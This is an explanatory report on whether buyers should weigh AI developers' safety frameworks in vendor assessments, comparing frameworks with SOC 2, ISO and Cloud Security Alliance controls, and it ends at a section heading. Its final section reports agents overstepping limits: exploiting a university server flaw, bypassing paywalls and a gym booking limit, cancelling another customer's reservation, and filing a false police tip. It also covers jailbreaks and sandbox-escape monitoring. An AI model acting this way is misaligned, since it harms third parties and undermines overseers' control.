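# Judging AI Vendors by Their Safety Frameworks

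## Safety frameworks and how organisations assess vendors

A safety framework is a published policy that sets out how an AI developer will find, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with making biological or chemical weapons, automated attacks on computer systems, and models escaping the control of the people running them. Companies use many names for these policies, including Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, define them as corporate policies that outline a developer's risk management practices and justify how those practices keep risk at an acceptable level.

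A vendor assessment is the set of checks an organisation makes on a supplier before signing a contract and while the contract runs. Banks, hospitals and public bodies have long assessed their software suppliers in this way. Many of those suppliers now build products on AI models trained by another company, which may have a safety framework. Buyers have to decide whether to consider that framework in the assessment and, if so, how much weight to give it.

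### An if-then commitment in practice

Most frameworks are based on if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold), the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Stelling and colleagues argue that both the ability and the safeguards should be measurable. They say a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold should have to reach a matching level of protection (a safeguard threshold), and should pause if it cannot.

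One such commitment applied to OpenAI's model Astra in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes the rules for these thresholds in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

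According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, with no human involved. The second is to devise new attack strategies and carry them out from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

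On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It based this conclusion on tests over the previous few days and on expert assessments. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. The Critical rule applies during development, so it took effect at once. OpenAI isolated its testing environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

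Less than four weeks later, on 3 September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra meets the Critical threshold and said that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, whether from misuse or from the model itself. Crossing the threshold therefore placed conditions on the release but did not prevent it.

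In this episode, an outsider can see a written definition, a dated announcement that the model might meet it, a list of safeguards and a pause on some work. But OpenAI itself judged both that the model had reached the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough, and "sufficiently minimize" is not defined numerically.

Other developers follow the same basic pattern in different forms. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels". When a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company may release it only after assessing that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* allows a model that would substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario to go ahead once Meta has defined, implemented and validated the safeguards. xAI (2026) commits to proceeding with a model only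 if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes the form of a table. For models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons, one column lists Anthropic's own planned protections, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, controls on who may bypass them, and rewards for people who find ways around them. Another column gives more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

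A buyer cannot tell from a safety framework's title what it contains. METR compared twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, but only nine gave conditions for halting deployment and only eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which makes it closer to an ordinary product-safety document than to a policy on catastrophic risk.

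### Origins, and the frameworks now in use

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, credits Anthropic as the first company to publish such a policy. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

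The practice of three companies became a wider promise that same month. On 21 May 2024 the British government published the text of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a Seoul summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks on how they would measure their models' risks. Sixteen companies signed initially, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI, and four more joined later.

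The commitments were voluntary, and not every signatory kept them. By December 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A buyer whose product depends on any of these eight developers should ask whether it has published anything since.

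The table below lists the twelve frameworks. The versions and dates for the first five come from the developers' own sites. Meta's date is that of its post *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the framework's new version and title. The versions and dates for the other seven come from METR's December 2025 list, so newer versions may exist.

| Developer | Framework | Version and date |
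| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, 8 April 2026 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | on METR's list, December 2025 |
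| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | on METR's list, December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | on METR's list, December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | on METR's list, December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | on METR's list, December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | on METR's list, December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | on METR's list, December 2025 |

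A buyer who asks a developer for "your safety framework" may now receive a different document from the one in the table. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for one from its signatories. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet these legal requirements. OpenAI states there that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. Google DeepMind does not appear to have one, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, tentatively welcomes this on the ground that a separate document was never necessary. If a developer has two documents, the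 buyer should read both and note which one contains the commitment it plans to rely on.

### How a buyer assesses a vendor

Procedures differ between organisations but usually follow much the same sequence. Suppose a hospital wants to buy an assistant that drafts discharge letters.

Hospital staff begin by writing down what the product must do, which patient data it will use and what would happen if it failed or gave wrong answers. These requirements determine how deep the assessment goes, since a tool that handles medical records deserves more scrutiny than one that books meeting rooms. At this stage the hospital also separates its floors, which exclude any vendor that fails them, from its weighted criteria, which only add or subtract points.

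Next the hospital sends each candidate a questionnaire, mostly about security, privacy and continuity of service, and asks for certificates or audit reports to support the answers. The answers are only the vendor's own account, whereas a certificate means that an outside auditor has at least examined something.

Assessors then mark each vendor on each criterion, multiply each mark by the criterion's weight and add up the results. Suppose the hospital marks from 0 to 5 and gives 40% of the weight to how well the product works, 30% to security and privacy, 20% to price and 10% to support. Vendor A, with marks of 4, 4, 4 and 3, totals 3.9, and Vendor B, with marks of 4, 3, 3 and 4, totals 3.5.

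Now suppose the hospital adds the developer's safety framework as a fifth criterion and shrinks the other weights in proportion. The developer of the model behind vendor A's product has no framework and scores 0, while the developer of the model behind vendor B's has an excellent one and scores 5. A still wins by about 0.13 points if the new criterion carries 5% of the weight, but B wins by 0.14 if it carries 10%. If the hospital instead requires a published framework, it rules out A before scoring. The figures are invented, but they show that the choice of weight can decide the purchase before anyone has read a framework.

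After choosing a vendor, the hospital negotiates a contract, which can turn some of the vendor's answers into obligations, such as reporting security incidents within a fixed time, giving notice of important changes or allowing an audit. Anything left out of the contract is much harder to enforce. The hospital then repeats a shorter version of the assessment, usually once a year, to check whether certificates have lapsed or the product has changed.

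A yearly review is slow by the standards of AI development. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, starting with a comprehensive rewrite. A hospital that read the policy in January 2026 and again a year later would find a different document.

### Where the framework's author sits

The hospital in this example does not buy a model. It buys a product at the end of a supply chain, which commonly runs like this:

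developer → cloud platform → software vendor → buyer

The developer trains the model, tests it for dangerous abilities and writes the safety framework. A cloud platform hosts the model and sells access to it. The software vendor builds the letter-drafting assistant on top, with its own instructions, interface and links to the hospital's records. Three contracts separate the hospital from the developer: the hospital's with the software vendor, the vendor's with the cloud platform, and the platform's with the developer.

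The questionnaire goes to the software vendor, which knows its own staff, servers and backups but may know no more than the public about the developer's capability thresholds. The vendor can forward the developer's framework, but it cannot promise that the developer will follow it and usually has no power to make it do so. Stelling and colleagues nonetheless say that companies building products on frontier models can use an assessment of frameworks to identify operational or liability risks they might inherit.

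Sometimes the vendor is also the developer. An organisation that subscribes directly to OpenAI's or Anthropic's products can put its questions to the company that wrote the safety framework. In other cases the roles overlap confusingly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have frameworks for their own models, but their cloud platforms also offer other developers' models. Amazon's thresholds, for example, apply to Amazon's own frontier models, so a buyer whose product uses another company's model through Amazon's cloud needs that company's framework rather than Amazon's.

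Software vendors also switch models, or use different models for different tasks. So before the hospital can know whose framework to read, it has to find out which models the product uses, who developed each of them and whether the vendor will give notice before changing them.

The hospital still has to decide whether to treat the developer's framework as a minimum requirement, a weighted criterion, or background information that earns no points. The answer depends on what evidence the hospital can get. The framework's text is freely available, but the developer wrote it. Outside researchers have graded such texts and given most of them low marks. Evidence that a developer did what it promised is harder to get, especially for a hospital three contracts removed from the developer.

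## What standard software-vendor criteria test, and what they leave out

When the hospital assesses the letter-drafting vendor, it will mostly collect documents that its assessors already know how to read. The University of Toronto's *Usage guide* for vendors includes a typical list: a completed security questionnaire, an ISO 27001 certificate with its Statement of Applicability, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Most buyers also check uptime, financial health, features and price. All of this evidence concerns how a company runs a service, not whether a developer should release a dangerous model. The newer AI standards cover only part of that question.

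### What each criterion attests

SOC 2 is an auditing scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A licensed accounting firm examines a company's controls (the procedures and technical measures that keep its service in order) and writes a report for the company to share with customers. The examination produces a report, not a certificate, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, so a buyer who hears that a vendor is "SOC 2 certified" should ask to read the report.

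The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) fall into five categories:

- **Security:** the company protects information and systems against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage.
- **Availability:** the system is there to use when the company has said it will be.
- **Processing integrity:** the system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with proper authorisation.
- **Confidentiality:** the company protects information that it has agreed to keep confidential.
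- **Privacy:** the company collects, uses, keeps and deletes personal information as it has promised.

Under the AICPA's definitions of these categories, an auditor compares the system with goals that the company set for itself. For example, in the definitions that Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria* reproduces, a system has to be available "to meet the entity's objectives".

According to a statement hosted by the Department of Labor (2022), auditors use one set of criteria to evaluate a company's description of its system and another, the trust services criteria, to evaluate the design and operating effectiveness of its controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, so buyers prefer it.

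SOC 2 reports can differ a good deal in the categories and products they cover. *The 5 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria Explained* (Falk, 2023) notes that only the security category is compulsory. OpenAI states that its report on ChatGPT's business products covers security, confidentiality, privacy and availability, which leaves out processing integrity. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products and shows which of three audit programmes applies to each, so a buyer has to find the product it is buying on the list.

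The SOC 2 report the hospital receives will normally cover the software vendor, and the auditor may exclude the controls of the vendor's own suppliers. In that case, a clean report on the letter-drafting assistant contains no findings about the company that trained the model.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and organisations can be certified against it. It sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an information security management system, including how security risks are assessed and treated (ISO/IEC, 2022). The requirements apply to organisations of any type or size, so an AI developer is certified on the same terms as any other company. A company that claims conformity must meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. It has more freedom over individual controls, and its Statement of Applicability records which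 ones it uses and why it left others out. A certificate shows that an outside body found a working system for managing security risks.

Security questionnaires cover more subjects. One widely used set is the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), from the membership organisation Shared Assessments. The *SIG EV Questionnaire* divides its questions into 21 risk domains, such as access control, physical security, privacy and operational resilience. One domain is artificial intelligence. Another, "Nth party management", concerns the vendor's own suppliers, and the hospital would expect the developer to come up there.

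The Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that also keeps a public registry of completed questionnaires. The Alliance's *Listings for xAI* describes the CAIQ as a set of yes, no or not-applicable questions, with room to justify each answer, that a customer can use to check a cloud provider against the Alliance's list of cloud controls. xAI's Grok has had an entry in the registry since January 2026. An entry like this shows a buyer which controls xAI says it has, but an auditor doesn't have to have tested them.

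Uptime terms commit the vendor to keeping the service available. A 99.9% commitment allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and a vendor that misses it usually credits the customer's next bill. Uptime measures only whether the service responds, so the figure would not change if the vendor replaced the model with a more capable one that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities, as long as the new model responded promptly.

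Financial viability checks are meant to show whether the vendor will survive the contract. Assessors read its accounts, look at how much it depends on a few customers or investors, and ask what would happen to the hospital's data if it failed. These checks are only loosely related to safety. A developer with plenty of money can pay for careful testing, but having the money does not oblige it to do any.

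The hospital judges features and price by trying the assistant on sample cases, having doctors mark the letters and working out the cost per letter. A good trial can reveal invented diagnoses or missing drug doses, but not whether the same model could help someone break into the hospital's network, because nobody tests that in a product trial.

### Why these checks miss the release decision

The case for a separate criterion rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

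1. The usual criteria test whether a company runs a known service securely and reliably.
2. Developers find out what dangerous abilities a frontier model has by testing it, and those abilities change from one model to the next.
3. Deciding whether to release such a model, and with what safeguards, is a separate process from running the service.
4. A vendor can therefore pass every usual check even if the developer behind its product has no such process.

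The claim about known services follows fairly directly from how the audits work. In a SOC 2 examination, the auditor checks the controls around the system as the company has described it in writing. That description cannot include anything the company does not yet know about its own model.

Standard vendor criteria and safety frameworks overlap in one area, information security. Stelling and colleagues include it among the things a safety framework should cover, because a thief who copies a model's weights also escapes every safeguard the developer has placed around the model. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are relevant evidence if the audit included the places where the developer trains and stores its models. A report on a chat product may not cover those places, so the buyer should check.

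A payroll program can issue payslips because somebody wrote the code for it, but a language model gains its abilities through training, so the developer has to test it afterwards to measure them. Stelling and colleagues note that these abilities can improve rapidly and unpredictably, possibly before adequate safeguards exist, and that an advanced model might even conceal them during a test. They add that better tools built around a model, or new methods of attack, can make stronger safeguards necessary even when the model itself has not changed.

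Anthropic's Mythos shows how large a change can be. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an independent panel grades nine AI companies, reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser. Mythos also wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. OpenAI's Astra is a similar case. Inspecting either company's backups or password rules would have given no warning.

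Ordinary programs have undiscovered dangers too, and penetration testers look for these flaws so that the developer can repair them. A model's ability to find vulnerabilities is not a flaw in the same sense, because it is part of what makes the model useful to people who defend computer systems. The developer cannot simply patch it out, and has to decide who may use the model, for what, and under what supervision.

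That decision is the separate process in the third premise. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026, models crossed thresholds that their own developers judged too consequential for release without robust restrictions. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. The questions at issue were what the model could do and whether its safeguards would hold, and Anthropic could have faced both even with flawless server logs.

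SOC 2's criteria for change management cover the release of a new model, since they require a company to test and approve changes to its software before putting them into use. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its own procedure. If that procedure requires a speed test, a security scan and a manager's signature, a release that has all three will pass. If the company never promised to test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, the auditor has no reason to record that the test is missing.

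### Certified developers with failing grades

If the argument is right, there should be developers with good certificates and poor safety frameworks. Cohere, which sells language models mainly to businesses, is one. Cohere (2025) announced on 27 June 2025 that it had been certified to ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI. Cohere's *Trust Center* lists both, along with SOC 2 Type 2. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues published scores for twelve developers' frameworks, and Cohere's came last, with 8%.

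Cohere's ISO 42001 certificate was less than six months old when the score appeared, so it was still within its term. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* explains that these certificates run for three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

Cohere does have a framework, so its case shows only that certificates can coexist with a very weak one. Mistral comes closer to having no process at all. Mistral states on its *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification* page that it complies with SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and the related privacy standard ISO 27701. The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks in July 2026 and recommended that it publish a full framework. Mistral may have unpublished internal procedures, but a buyer has no way to judge them.

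xAI is a less clear-cut example. xAI's *Security* (2026) page, last updated in May, states that the company is SOC 2 Type 2 compliant. The Future of Life Institute gave it a D for safety frameworks and an F overall, and found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, though, and xAI published a new version of its framework on 30 June. The criticism therefore applies to the older text, and a buyer should check whether the new one has dealt with it.

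| Developer | Attestations it reports | Result for its safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohere | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 | 8%, lowest of twelve (Stelling and colleagues) |
| Mistral | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 27701 | F (Future of Life Institute) |
| xAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | D (Future of Life Institute) |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 | C+ (Future of Life Institute) |

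The comparison between Mistral and OpenAI is the most useful one for a buyer. Both report SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, and OpenAI also reports two other standards, one on cloud security and one on personal data in the cloud. If the hospital scores security and privacy from these documents, products built on the two companies' models will score about the same. The same panel of experts rated OpenAI's safety framework second only to Anthropic's and placed Mistral's at the low end of its range. Giving the security criterion more weight will not make that difference appear in the hospital's total.

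Cohere did badly, but even the best of the twelve frameworks scored only 34%, so "failing" needs some qualification. Stelling and colleagues also score whether a document contains commitments, not how well the developer carries them out. And a poor grade doesn't prove that a product is dangerous to its users. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes this point about the Institute's grades, which it considers more useful for comparing how vendors govern themselves than for ranking products. That is enough for the argument here, because its conclusion is about the process behind a model and not the quality of discharge letters.

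### Whether AI-specific standards close the gap

A procurement officer could accept all of this but argue that the problem lies with old standards. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, dates from 2023, and the Cloud Security Alliance has published a catalogue of AI controls. The officer would then have the hospital add both to its list and leave safety frameworks to specialists.

ISO/IEC 42001 is roughly the AI equivalent of ISO 27001, the security standard. It sets requirements for a management system and applies to organisations that develop AI as well as those that only use it. A certified organisation has to assess and treat the risks of its AI systems and consider how those systems affect individuals and society. An annex lists controls on subjects such as internal roles, channels for reporting concerns, impact assessment, data quality, testing and monitoring.

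The control in that annex closest to a release decision has the organisation write a deployment plan and make sure the system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. But the organisation largely works out those requirements for itself and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could leave capability thresholds and a stopping commitment out of its management system, and the auditor would check them only if they were included. Cohere, for example, holds the certificate, and METR found no capability thresholds in the company's framework.

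The hospital could receive ISO 42001 certificates from its software vendor and its cloud platform even if the developer that trained the model has none. Salesforce, for example, has a certificate for its AI platform and its Agentforce and Slack AI products. Manfra (2024), a Google Cloud executive, announced one for that company's AI management system.

The Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is more concrete. It has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including a domain of 13 controls on model security (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). A companion questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, has 320 questions. A company can earn Level 1 of a scheme called STAR for AI by submitting its own answers to the Alliance's registry. Level 2 involves a third-party audit.

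The matrix also has separate guidance for different parts of the supply chain: model developers, application builders, cloud providers and customers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) set out what an auditor should examine at the company that trains the model. Eight of the controls cover subjects close to those of a safety framework.

| Control | What it requires of the developer | What a strong safety framework would add |
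| --- | --- | --- |
| GRC-02, risk management | A documented programme, sponsored by leadership, for identifying, treating and accepting AI risks | A limit on the risk that leaders may accept |
| GRC-04, policy exceptions | An approved process for any departure from policy | Commitments that executives cannot waive |
| GRC-10, impact assessment | Regular evaluation of ethical, societal, operational, legal and security impacts | A result that would block release |
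| GRC-12, ethics committee | A committee that reviews AI applications, with standards for approving models | Authority that survives disagreement with executives |
| GRC-15, human supervision | Means for people to oversee and control the AI system | Oversight of the company's own release decision |
| AIS-05, security testing | A testing strategy with acceptance criteria for new versions | Named dangerous abilities and the level at which each triggers safeguards |
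| MDS-06, attack analysis | An assessment of adversarial threats specific to each model | An assessment of attacks that people could carry out with the model |
| MDS-10, monitoring | Continuous tracking of the model's performance | Tracking of dangerous abilities as they grow |

These controls are useful because they require a developer to test a new model against adversaries, including for misuse, before deploying it. Other controls in the matrix require the developer to filter harmful inputs and outputs, log how people use the model, and use digital signatures to verify that nobody has tampered with it. Safety frameworks rely on the same kinds of safeguards. A Level 2 audit could give a buyer better evidence that these safeguards work than a framework's own description does.

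The model-security domain, however, mostly covers attacks on the model. The threats listed for MDS-06 are poisoned training data, malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, theft of the model by repeated querying, and inputs crafted to evade its defences. Safety frameworks, by contrast, deal mainly with people using the model to cause harm, or the model acting harmfully by itself. The risk programme in GRC-02 has a similar emphasis to the model-security domain. Its examples for auditors include bias, declining accuracy, data leakage and manipulation by attackers. A developer could add mass-casualty weapons to its risk register, but the guidelines for that control do not prompt an auditor to look for them.

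The matrix includes thresholds for performance. Under MDS-10, an auditor checks that the developer has set a baseline and an acceptable range for each performance measure, so that staff notice when the model gets worse. A capability threshold instead applies when a model gets better at something dangerous. A model could suddenly become excellent at writing exploits without triggering an alert under MDS-10.

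AIS-05 is more promising, since a developer needs acceptance criteria for new versions and could include a dangerous-capability test among them. Under AIS-03, auditors confirm that the developer uses security measurements to decide whether to promote a model or roll it back. Together, these controls could support something like a stopping commitment, but neither obliges the company to hold a model back until its safeguards reach a stated level. The developer also chooses the acceptance criteria, and the control text for AIS-05 pairs security and compliance with "meeting organizational delivery goals".

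GRC-04 is the control that comes closest to covering executive override. A developer must document who may approve an exception to policy, on what grounds and until when, and a governance body should review exceptions regularly. The guidelines mention ad hoc model releases as deviations for auditors to sample. The auditor then verifies that somebody formally requested and approved an exception. If the procedure lets the chief executive approve exceptions, a chief executive who wants to release a model early can formally approve the release and still comply with the control.

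The ethics committee in GRC-12 is closer to an independent check. Its members must have no conflict of interest in the applications they review, and it must have established standards for approving models. The control does not specify whether the company's leadership must accept the committee's decisions. This question remains open even for developers with detailed frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, for example, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

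None of the matrix's 15 governance controls or 13 model-security controls requires a developer to set capability thresholds, stop if safeguards fall short, or limit executives' power to overrule a safety judgement. The AI-CAIQ's 320 questions follow the same controls, so a buyer probably won't learn about those commitments from the answers unless the developer volunteers them.

The matrix's published mappings to other standards can give a different impression. Bregkou reports that ISO 42001 fully matches 145 of the 247 controls, partly matches 97 and has no equivalent for five. For the European Union's AI Act the figures are 50, 112 and 85. Bregkou attributes the gaps in the Act largely to infrastructure security, which the Act does not prescribe. These counts show only how much of the matrix appears in the other text, so a duty in European law that the matrix lacks would not show up in them.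 A vendor's "EU AI Act mapping" therefore provides very little evidence on severe risks.

The SIG has moved in the same direction as the matrix. Shared Assessments' announcement of the *2026 SIG Workbook* (2025) describes new references to ISO 42001, intended to help buyers assess a supplier's AI practices for fairness, transparency and accountability. It is reasonable for a hospital to care about these in a tool that writes about patients. But they mostly concern how an AI system affects people in ordinary use, and a model that is fair to every patient can still be capable of serious harm when used by someone else.

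The guidance written for customers may be the most useful part of the matrix for the hospital. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) include checks that a buyer does not rely solely on its providers' audits, that it assesses the risks of upstream companies such as the model developer, and that it has a way to review new model versions. One control has the buyer ask the developer for assurance documents about its development practices. A hospital that already follows this guidance could request the safety framework at the same time, but it would have to write its own questions about thresholds, stopping and override.

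## Why a buyer has a stake in the developer's safety framework

The hospital's finance director could reasonably object to staff spending time writing extra questions about thresholds, stopping and override. Most victims of the catastrophes that safety frameworks address would have no connection to the contract. The hospital wants accurate discharge letters, and a better framework would not make them more accurate.

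The hospital's choice of vendor would hardly protect it, even where it would be among the victims. Criminals who wanted to break into hospital networks would use whichever model they could get. The hospital's computers would be just as vulnerable if it wrote its own letters with a model from the most careful developer in the industry.

A buyer may have two reasons to care about the developer's safety framework, and each needs its own evidence. It may have a private interest if weaknesses in the framework could interrupt its service, change its product or land it in legal trouble. It may also accept a public responsibility for the kind of development its money supports.

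### Losing a model, and getting a different one back

The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 also applied to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June 2026, three days after the company released both models, and barred all foreign nationals from using either. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, and because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

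Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute and lost access at 9:59 that evening. The error message recommended an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a product that could switch to one of them would have kept running, though less well.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the suspension at 19 days. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there. Those customers could easily have included a hospital three contracts away from the developer.

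The restored service was also different. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks suspicious requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. The classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Subscribers on several plans could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits.

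Another safeguard would matter more to a hospital. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. If the hospital had promised patients that no supplier would keep their records, its software vendor could have broken that promise by moving the assistant to Fable 5, without changing anything the doctors saw.

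It is unclear whether a better safety framework would have prevented the withdrawal. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could write the same code, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. But a government official told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

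On either account, stricter thresholds would probably not have helped. Anthropic had already spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US and British governments and outside groups, and had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. The Future of Life Institute's panel also gave Anthropic's framework its highest grade that July. A hospital that had relied on that grade would have chosen a supplier whose newest models were unavailable for 19 days.

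Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A framework that already contained such a scale and a procedure for alerting officials might have shortened the dispute, but it could not have guaranteed any outcome, because the government had published no standard for the developer to meet. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department had not even made the order or its reasons public.

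The delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a simpler case. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked the company to restrict the launch while the administration worked out how to test new models. OpenAI began on 26 June with a preview for about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Buyers outside that group kept the services they were using, but any that had planned a product around the new model had to wait. A better framework at OpenAI would hardly have changed this, because the government lacked its own testing process.

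### Agents that exceed their instructions

A hospital might later let its assistant book follow-up appointments or send the letters it drafts. The assistant would then be an agent, a model that takes actions as well as produces text, and its mistakes would affect other people directly.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes agents taking unintended actions on real websites. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In other cases, Claude bypassed a restriction to reach public data that normally required a fee. Anthropic considers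 the real-world impact minimal.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form on 18 July, while it was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

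A better framework could have affected this case only if it covered more than catastrophic abilities. Filling in a web form crosses no capability threshold, so a developer with excellent rules on biological weapons could still miss it. Rules for monitoring agents used internally, reviewing their logs within a fixed time and notifying anyone affected could have shortened the 72 days, and might have led someone to notice the gap in the instructions.

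But the details of the monitoring matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model when it tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Claude was supposed to be using live webpages in the Philadelphia test, so it isn't clear that the classifier would have stopped the tip. After reviewing the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

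These incidents happened at the developer, so they are indirect evidence of what a customer would experience. A case from ordinary use is closer to the hospital's situation. In August the security firm Aikido recreated an incident in which an Australian software developer's agent had exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that in nine of ten runs, Claude Opus 4.6 bypassed the simulated gym's limit on when customers could book. In two runs it also cancelled another customer's reservation, because the booking system did not check whether the agent had permission to do so. If a hospital's appointment system had the same flaw, a patient could lose their slot. Proper permission checks would prevent that more reliably than anything in the developer's safety framework.

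### Whether liability passes to the buyer

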